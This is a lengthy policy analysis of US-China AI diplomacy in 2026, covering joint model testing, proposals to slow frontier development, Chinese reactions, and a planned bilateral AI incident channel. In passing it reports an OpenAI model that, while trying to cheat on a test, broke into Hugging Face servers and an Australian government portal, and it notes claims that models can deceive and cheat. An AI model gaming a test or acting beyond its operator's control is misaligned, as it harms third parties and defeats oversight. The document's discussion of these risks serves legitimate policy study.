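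The history doesn't fit the pattern well. Biden agreed to AI talks in 2023, when Chinese models were much further behind, and he kept the chip controls in place. Washington has often negotiated and applied pressure at the same time. Even if the observers are right, a small American lead is a reason for China to negotiate soon, while it can get better terms.

Chinese experts also doubt that an American promise will outlast the president who makes it. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by Yao Xu and three colleagues, warns that divisions in American politics and a hard line on China could limit what any agreement achieves. NCAFP (2026), a foreign policy group in New York, thought Beijing would not offer enough for a major deal because it expected Washington to return to competition. Geopolitechs describes a more specific fear, that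 China might accept limits and a later American government might then use the arrangement to accuse it of breaking the rules.

American policy on Mythos soon gave them more reason for doubt. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check who was foreign, so it had taken the models offline everywhere. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, compared the ban to Cold War tactics.

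Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, is more hopeful. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he points out that Biden held AI talks with China and that Trump's government also promised to cooperate on AI after a summit in Busan in 2025. He takes this as a sign that both American parties see the need for cooperation. But the Trump administration had let the official dialogue lapse for more than a year, so China would be better protected by choosing forms of cooperation that bring immediate benefits. If Washington abandoned an exchange of testing methods, for example, China would still have what it had learned. American officials also have doubts about China, and complain that it often fails to answer the existing military hotline.

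### Who has the right to set the rules

Chinese participants in the unofficial talks ask why the United States should lead on AI safety when it has no comprehensive federal AI law. They say China already regulates AI through several agencies. Li makes a similar complaint in public, accusing Washington of letting a few companies set the technology's direction.

American experts reply that existing laws on consumer protection and cybersecurity apply to AI, and that California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The California law became less reassuring after Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curb the states' power to regulate AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leading companies' cooperation with the government on new models had been entirely voluntary. If so, Washington would have trouble promising China that an American company would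 report an accident or delay a release.

China had no comprehensive AI law either, though its binding rules on public chatbots went further than any US federal rules. This comparison gives China a good reason to refuse American supervision but not to refuse talks, because a Chinese official who thinks American laboratories are poorly regulated should want to know more about what they are building.

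Another Chinese concern is that a deal between China and the United States would look like a "G2", in which they set the rules for everyone else. That would undercut China's support for the UN and its claim to speak for developing countries. On 5 June Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

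Other Chinese experts think China and the United States have to act first. An essay from CICIR, published on the eve of the summit, argued that only these two countries had the resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance. Yao and his colleagues would leave crises, military risks and misuse of models to the two governments, and fair access to AI to bodies with wider membership. A bilateral approach works for a hotline, which does not reduce the UN's role. It would be harder to defend if Beijing and Washington agreed on a safety standard and then expected countries that had no part in writing it to comply.

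### A joint test of a Chinese model

The last of the six objections is that inspection can become espionage. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says safety tests must not serve as "a pretext for intrusive audits" of a model's weights, training data or core engineering. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some Americans have the same fear about China. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft.

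The risk depends on how much the testers can see. Suppose Chinese and American experts want to know whether a new Chinese model could break into an electricity grid's software. In a "black-box" test, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and the testers can only send it queries. They might give it a copy of the software with planted flaws, ask it to find and exploit them, and count how often it succeeds. In a "white-box" test, they can also examine the model's weights, code and training data.

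| | Queries alone | Access to weights, code and data |
|---|---|---|
| Can establish | That the model has a dangerous ability, if it succeeds; how well its safeguards resist the attacks tried | What it can do once someone removes its safeguards; whether it is the version the developer releases; whether the developer trained it on the test questions |
| Cannot establish | That it lacks the ability, if it fails; that the developer submitted its real model | That it is safe in every situation |
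| Exposes | Its abilities and weak points; answers that a rival could use for distillation | Also the model itself, the developer's methods, and any industrial or government data used in training |

The difference matters most when the model fails the task. Testers who can only query the model can't tell whether it lacks the skill, was trained to refuse, or needs a better prompt. If they have the weights, they can train the refusals away and test it again, as someone who stole the weights might. They could still miss something, because researchers understand only part of what happens inside a large model.

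Testers may also reveal through their questions which attacks they know about and which they fear. Singer thinks neither country should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous.

From China's side, according to Geopolitechs, deep inspection would probably cross a red line, but promises checked only by queries might be too hard to verify. American experts who take part in the unofficial talks reply that cooperation on testing does not require either country to hand over its core models.

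The objection is also weaker for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The US government's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 without a joint programme and judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models. But developers of open-weight models can still keep their code and training data secret, and outsiders cannot test a model before its release, when testing would be most useful.

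As a compromise, the two countries could design a test together, run it separately on their own models and compare the results. Singer gives some reason to think this could work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Parallel tests would help two governments that wanted to learn from each other, but would not catch one determined to hide a result.

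### Conditions for cooperation

Cai sets three conditions for joint work with the United States. China Daily, a state newspaper aimed at foreign readers, published them on the day Xi and Trump met, but they are a scholar's proposals, not the government's.

Her first condition is reciprocity. The two countries could share testing methods, compatible formats for results and reports of safety incidents, but China would not treat American test results as an international standard. In the joint test, American models would have to face the same scrutiny as Chinese ones. Anthropic's refusal in Singapore suggests that American companies would resist too.

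She also wants to limit the scope of cooperation. It could cover cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command, but should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. This condition is the hardest to reconcile with the American agenda. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the risks planned for discussion included an attack by non-state actors using open-source tools. If a Chinese company published a model as good at hacking as Mythos, the two governments could not keep it away from criminals without restricting open-source AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Reuters that one side sees AI as a proliferation risk to contain, while the other sees containment as an attack on a general-purpose technology.

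Cai's third condition is openness to other countries. She wants the UN, standards bodies and groups such as BRICS to take part, and she wants China and the United States to help poorer countries with computing power, data and training.

Xiao Qian proposes starting with more limited cooperation. In an essay for Tsinghua CISS, she describes a deep lack of trust and doubts that a sweeping framework is realistic. She recommends talks on testing, shared definitions, crisis simulations, and channels for reporting incidents. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she singles out cyberattacks and biological misuse, and warns that a government might mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A channel for asking what had happened would reduce that danger without revealing how any model works. She asks Washington to stop treating every part of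 AI governance as a matter of containment, but she doesn't make lifting chip controls a condition for cooperation.

Her proposals build on work already under way. Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution had held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and had each published three glossaries of AI terms. In late April three American researchers went to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control over AI. Their paper *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue.

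Sun is most cautious about military AI. He would start from the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and take it to the UN. China and the United States could then study each step in a decision to use nuclear weapons and agree where AI must not be involved. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and he would leave other strategic weapons to unofficial talks at first. His civilian agenda is much broader and includes jobs, climate and public health, as well as loss of control and terrorist misuse.

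Some Chinese scholars would go further than Cai. Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, suggests in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026) that the two countries classify risks together, work jointly on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and recognise each other's standards. Xiao also wants clearer safety thresholds for high-risk uses. Mutual recognition of standards would require each country to accept some of the other's judgements about what is safe.

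## June to mid-September 2026: why China rejected calls to slow down

In May, Chinese scholars set out conditions for talks, shared testing and warnings about accidents. In June, some American developers began to discuss "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the rate at which companies make frontier models more capable. They wanted this as an option, but it would require much more of China than the earlier measures.

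### What the Americans proposed

On 4 June Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its own software. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might one day design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rare faults in one model could then multiply in later ones until people lost control. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to slow or pause development, and expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would start and end a pause and who would settle disputes. Favaro and Clark were asking for the means to carry out a pause, although Fortune (2026) reported this as a call for an industry-wide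 pause.

In July, an OpenAI model trying to cheat on a test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then asked the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

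1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side would verify compliance.

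The third step would cover military uses of biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon said they agreed with him.

Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). But he wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

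In this plan, the chip controls are meant to keep America first, but they are also meant as a safety measure, because American companies can slow down only while they have a lead to give up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) noted that Amodei acknowledged this limit. *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying*, a November editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, argued more bluntly that the closer China gets to the frontier, the harder it will be for America to slow its research.

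The second and third steps work against each other. Chip controls may make it easier for American companies to slow down without China, but they also give China less reason to join them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while Washington restricted China's access to the computing power needed to reach the frontier. Amodei kept both demands, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summed up the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

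### How Chinese officials and state media replied

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development, but did not say whether China would slow down.

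In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives" of various kinds (散播各种威胁叙事). That could mean warnings about AI, warnings about China, or both, and Amodei's essay contained both. Xinhua's headline writers chose the first meaning, "AI threat narratives". If they were right, the ministry was dismissing the danger of AI as well as the accusation against China, which would be hard to reconcile with Xi's own July warning about loss of control.

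The Commerce Ministry was harsher. Stan quotes it as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". That day's Associated Press reports mention the ministry only in connection with a separate dispute over American accusations that Chinese companies copied US models, so it may have been responding to more than the essay. Either way, it objected to American dominance and did not address how fast AI should be developed.

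Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his article on AI the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so it was probably not a reply, but it is still evidence of what the security apparatus feared. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, Chen wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, and he named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. He thought this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also warned that foreign spy agencies were using AI to collect state data and trade secrets, and wanted China to speed up building a system for managing AI risks.

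A minister with these fears should have welcomed an American slowdown, which would delay the next generation of hacking tools and give China time to catch up. The hostile replies were therefore most likely a reaction to the chip controls and the talk of a Chinese threat that came with the proposal.

Global Times attacked the proposal more directly, though it speaks with less authority than the ministries. In an editorial on 13 September, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said Amodei's real aim was to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. It also argued that leaving China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI (quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, 2026). That is a reason to include China in a slowdown, and it fits badly with the rest of the editorial.

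The newspaper also interviewed three researchers, whose arguments did not depend on denying that AI was dangerous. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had recently proposed incident channels between the two countries, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, thought an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as decisive for national security.

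A post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state media, said the United States would have to show that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies before the two countries could hold substantive talks. This condition is reasonable as a demand for equal treatment, and Amodei's first step would partly meet it. But the account does not decide when the government talks. The two governments were already planning to discuss frontier risks in mid-September, and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that they should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

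### Had China "already rejected" a slowdown?

David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to Trump, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The Chinese statements reported that week don't support him. Guo criticised the way Amodei made his case, the Commerce Ministry criticised American ambitions, and Yuyuan Tantian set a condition for talks. Global Times did reject Amodei's plan, but a tabloid editorial cannot commit the state. The clearest refusal came from business, when Huawei's Xu Zhijun called for Chinese developers to speed up.

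The US government had also not proposed a slowdown to China. The proposals came from companies and their employees, and Trump dismissed them on 13 September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that negative forces were exaggerating the danger. Xi had not publicly rejected a slowdown.

Sacks may have known of a private refusal, and he may be right about what China would do. Hajdari saw no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down, and Chinese policy was to spread AI as quickly as possible. But a government that hasn't been asked can still negotiate, and it has less room to do so once others announce its answer. The confusion spread easily. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributed "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, presenting a newspaper's insult as a decision by China's head of state.

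### Motive, verification and fairness

The most detailed Chinese criticism, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), appeared on 17 June, before Amodei's essay. In it, Yao Xu and four colleagues analysed the June report.

Yao and his colleagues began with Anthropic's financial interests. On 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It published its report three days later and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after that. Yao and his colleagues observed that the figures meant to show danger, such as a 52-fold speed-up in one coding task, also showed investors how good Anthropic's models were. They also thought it significant that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but wanted to slow down now that Anthropic was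 a leader.

Amodei has since answered the last point. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then, whereas today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers. The new releases also don't break Anthropic's promise, since it offered to slow down only if others did. The Fudan researchers are right that the offer required nothing of Anthropic when it was made. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it benefits, and the attack on Hugging Face, a month after their analysis, both embarrassed a competitor and supported Anthropic's case.

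Their argument about verification is stronger. A company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders would struggle to detect an improved algorithm. There is no agreed standard or independent body for checking that a laboratory has stopped. In May, the US military had also arranged for eight companies to supply AI to its classified networks, where foreign inspectors are unlikely to be allowed. Anthropic had cited a nuclear treaty as a precedent, but a treaty can take years to negotiate, while models change within months.

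Favaro and Clark had conceded much of this, including the "enormous" incentive to cheat, since whoever continued in secret might inherit the lead. Sacks made the same argument about China, saying that Americans could neither trust it nor verify what it did. Because a Fudan institute and a White House adviser both think cheating would go unnoticed, each has reason to expect the other side to cheat. Verification is therefore the obvious subject for joint technical work, but neither of them recommended such work.

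Yao and his colleagues added that no pause could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers working on AI. But the proposal applied only to developers at or near the frontier, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who advises the State Council, said in July that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to build the largest models.

Their remaining concern was fairness. Anthropic refuses to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but these limits still allow most foreign intelligence work. It had reportedly placed six engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations, which the Council on Foreign Relations presumed were aimed at China and Iran. Anthropic had written in a May paper about the state of the AI race in 2028 that democracies must lead and should avoid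 making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was not a neutral party. That is a good reason not to let the company judge who had complied with a slowdown. It is less relevant to whether there should be a slowdown, because any workable agreement would be between governments and would bind Anthropic too.

The Fudan group that dismissed Anthropic's pause as unworkable was more open to limits in general. In their July report on global governance, Yao and colleagues recommended red lines for intolerable risks, including the loss of control of highly autonomous systems, and "reciprocal negative constraints", meaning promises by each side not to do certain things. They also admitted that governments might wait too long, because nobody can tell when AI has reached a dangerous stage.

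### How far behind is China?

Whether a slowdown would hurt China depends partly on how far it is behind the United States. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Sacks has spoken of six to nine months.

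These estimates compare publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months and estimates the true gap at about nine. The gap may also be growing. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a 2 December column in the Hindustan Times, cites a Reuters report that tighter American controls on chips and copying were already slowing Chinese progress.

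Chinese writers often prefer to cite the 2.7% American lead in users' preferences, which Yao and his colleagues used in July as evidence that the gap had effectively closed. Both this figure and a seven-month lag can be accurate, because users may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal for difficult work, and even a small difference in scores can take months to make up. The claim that the gap has closed also contradicts Chinese critics' argument that an equal slowdown would keep China in second place.

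Computing power separates the two countries more clearly than test scores. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk uses. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's overall advantage at about nine to one. At either ratio, Chinese planners have reason to fear that China's lag will grow once AI does most AI research, because computing power will then determine how many AI systems each country can put to work on research.

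### What a three-month delay would do

Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries normally advance at the same speed. The table shows the gap depending on whether each country delays for three months.

| | United States continues | United States delays |
|---|---|---|
| **China continues** | 7 months | 4 months |
| **China delays** | 10 months | 7 months |

Whatever the United States does, China ends up three months closer to it by continuing than by delaying. The United States likewise always keeps a longer lead by continuing. Two governments that cared only about rank would therefore both continue, even though delaying together would leave the gap unchanged.

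Beijing may still see an unchanged gap as a loss, because China does not plan to stay seven months behind. A joint delay would postpone the day it catches up. A lasting speed limit, which Amodei told CBS he wanted in the long run, would be worse. If both countries halved their speed, China would need 14 months to make the progress that now takes it seven. A ceiling on capability would help China, because American companies would have to stop there while Chinese ones caught up. China's interest in a slowdown therefore depends heavily on the kind of slowdown, and Chinese critics have mostly ignored a ceiling, which would suit China best.

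In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat would make refusing worse for China, but it would also look like more of the pressure that Chinese officials complain about.

A danger shared by both countries can matter more to China than its rank against the United States. In an invented example, China gains 1 point for each month of the gap it closes and loses 1,000 points if uncontrolled AI causes a disaster. If the United States delays and China continues, China closes three months of the gap and gains 3 points. Leaving aside the economic cost of waiting, China does better to join the delay if doing so lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points.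 The example shows that a government which took the danger seriously would not need to think disaster very likely to have reason to join.

The case for China slowing down depends on how much safety its own delay would add. As long as American models are well ahead, the first model able to escape control will probably be American, so an American delay would provide most of the protection. If only the US slowed down, China could hope to gain that protection and also narrow the gap. This reasoning weakens as China approaches the frontier, because its own models become as likely as America's to cause a disaster.

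Under Anthropic's June condition, American companies would slow down only if Chinese ones verifiably did, so China could not narrow the gap from seven months to four by continuing while they slowed. Either both countries would delay or neither would, and the gap would be seven months in both cases. Even a modest fear of disaster might then justify waiting. This depends on being able to detect cheating, so the verification problem matters more than Anthropic's motives.

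The figure of four months also probably exaggerates what China would gain from an American delay. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not copy American models, buy the same training data later at a lower price, or use techniques that others have already proved. If American companies finished new models but waited six months to release them, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on computing power or on AI-assisted research would reduce the American lead more. Even then, the lead would shrink less than one might expect, because each further advance takes many times more computing power and China is short of chips.

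If this is right, American regulators could slow their own companies without waiting for Beijing. It would also weaken the American argument, which Sacks used, that China's refusal makes a slowdown impossible.

### Distillation

Much of this learning is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. In the week before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States wanted to monopolise the industry.

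Anthropic alleged in February that Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude, with MiniMax collecting about 13 million of them. In September it attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The Institute for Progress estimates that China's shortage of computing power would leave it 13 months behind without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lag by about six and a half months.

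The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies got their material by evading Anthropic's restrictions on access from China. Many Americans see the campaigns as evidence that China would cheat on a slowdown. The timing gave Chinese officials a different reason for distrust. Within a few days, the US government accused Chinese companies of theft, and the head of Anthropic, which said it was a victim, called for both a slowdown and a crackdown on distillation. The crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not anyone slowed down.

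### Human control, Xue Lan and WAICO

Xi had set out his position eight weeks before Amodei's essay, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. His demand that AI always remain under human control partly overlaps with the American proposals, because a system that builds its successors without people is hard to describe as under human control. But he said nothing about slowing down. He urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Releasing open models rapidly would make a later slowdown harder to enforce.

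Xue Lan came closer to the American position in a People's Daily interview at the end of July (translated by Pekingnology, 2026). He called loss of control the most concerning risk of AI, and said that people must keep ultimate control even if they come to treat AI as a partner. He also mentioned, without objecting, that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly, but described AI improving itself without human engineers and said that this stage "must be avoided".

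This is the same danger that Favaro and Clark had described in June, and the Party's own newspaper printed the warning. Xue speaks for himself, and he did not endorse a slowdown. He accepted that fear of falling behind is part of China's collective memory, but added that China was now among the leaders and therefore had a responsibility to find the way forward. His argument that strength brings a duty of care is a better basis for cooperation than Chinese planners' argument in 2017 that the country had to hurry because it was weak, although he also said there was little reason to expect more from the United States.

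China launched WAICO at the same conference, and Xi presented it as an answer to developing countries that wanted a say in the rules. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos were among its 29 founding members, and no major Western democracy joined. According to Hajdari, China is staffing it from its own ministries. Xue said it would complement the United Nations by turning ideas into action, and did not mention any power to inspect laboratories or halt training runs. The United States is not a member, so WAICO could not arrange a slowdown between the two leading countries even if its members wanted one.

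## Mid-September to December 2026: an AI dialogue and an incident channel

Eight days after Amodei's essay appeared, American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI since Geneva. On the evening of 20 September, a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

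The same officials were also negotiating tariffs. China's Commerce Ministry treated the AI session as part of a round of trade consultations and named Bessent and He as heads of the new dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This partly fixed the mismatch between technical experts and diplomats that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* described in the Geneva talks. Bessent and He are counterparts, and both are senior enough to make commitments. But neither is an AI specialist, and a dispute over tariffs or chips can now easily delay talks about AI accidents. Xiao had warned earlier that month of an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities know the most about frontier risks but only governments can manage a national crisis.

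### What the two governments published

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account on the evening of the 25th, and China published a list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day. AI is seventh on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The table compares the AI paragraphs as they appear in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

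| | Chinese text | US text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Status | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | The two countries "established" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" | The same, for "SI incidents" |
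| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Testing, human control, limits on models | Nothing | Nothing |

The two governments promised the same things. Both also wrote of the "next" exchange, so both counted the New York meeting as the first.

The two governments differed over what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept writing "AI". This should not affect which incidents the channel covers, since both terms refer to the same technology.

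Most of what is known about the agenda comes from the American side. Bessent said later talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither official text mentions these subjects. On 28 September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, but he named no risk that China wanted to discuss. Xiao had already complained that Beijing had published no clear agenda or objectives, which left Americans to propose many of the topics.

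### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command" of AI.

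China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and offered to expand cooperation in trade, science and technology, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Two days later, an editorial in China Daily supported the AI dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the Chinese account, Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump also called for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that this account describes no specific safety mechanism. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for a stable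 relationship, and Xi said the key was to carry out what they had already agreed, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

Any claim that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI rests on what Americans said afterwards. Bessent described an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported Trump as saying that both leaders wanted regulations. But in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. These accounts are at most evidence of a spoken understanding about military use, and they do not establish that the leaders agreed on any rule for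 civilian models.

### Did the November session take place?

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November, and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to work out the agenda and participants. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's commentary for Caixin, appeared on 24 November with a note that the talks were still due that month. As of 5 December, neither government was known to have announced that the session had taken place, who had attended or what it had achieved.

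This silence is unusual. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* shows that the Commerce Ministry announced the September session on 24 September, the day after that round of consultations ended. Chinese and American officials then discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry reported the talks the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two governments were therefore still meeting and publicising their meetings in the week when the AI session was due.

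A postponement seems more likely than a secret meeting, although governments may be more discreet about AI accidents than about farm products. Officials may also have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the November exchange. If they postponed the session, it is not known which side asked. UDN's report describes the September agreement as a promise to meet again by the end of the year, so a December session could still fulfil it. Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

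### What an incident channel needs

To be reliable, a channel for AI incidents needs a definition of an incident, a threshold for sending an alert, named contacts on each side, and a duty to reply. By early December the two governments had published none of these. Bessent had offered parts of a threshold when he spoke of threats to national security in September and of "serious incidents" in November, but these were vague, American descriptions.

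The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the details matter. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain them. If the channel had existed, American officials would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing about the attack.

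*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asking whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Including stolen models would cause trouble at once, because Washington might want the channel to cover distillation, and Beijing might want it to cover foreign interference with supply chains. If each government added its own grievance to the definition, they would use the channel to trade accusations instead of warnings. A narrower definition would cover any AI system that acts outside its operator's control and enters someone else's system. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet that definition.

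**Threshold.** It is less clear that the attack would have met Bessent's standard of a threat to national security, because the victim was a private company, and Washington could reasonably have kept quiet. But Chinese laboratories also publish models on Hugging Face, so Beijing would have wanted to know whether the agents had tampered with any files. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government data portal, and a similar attack on a Chinese ministry would be much more dangerous. A threshold based on harm would tend to produce alerts only after the agents had done damage. One based on loss of control would produce earlier but more frequent alerts, and each would embarrass an American or Chinese company.

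Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests that the two countries agree on how to classify incidents. Officials could then report minor cases routinely and use the emergency line for incidents that might look like an attack.

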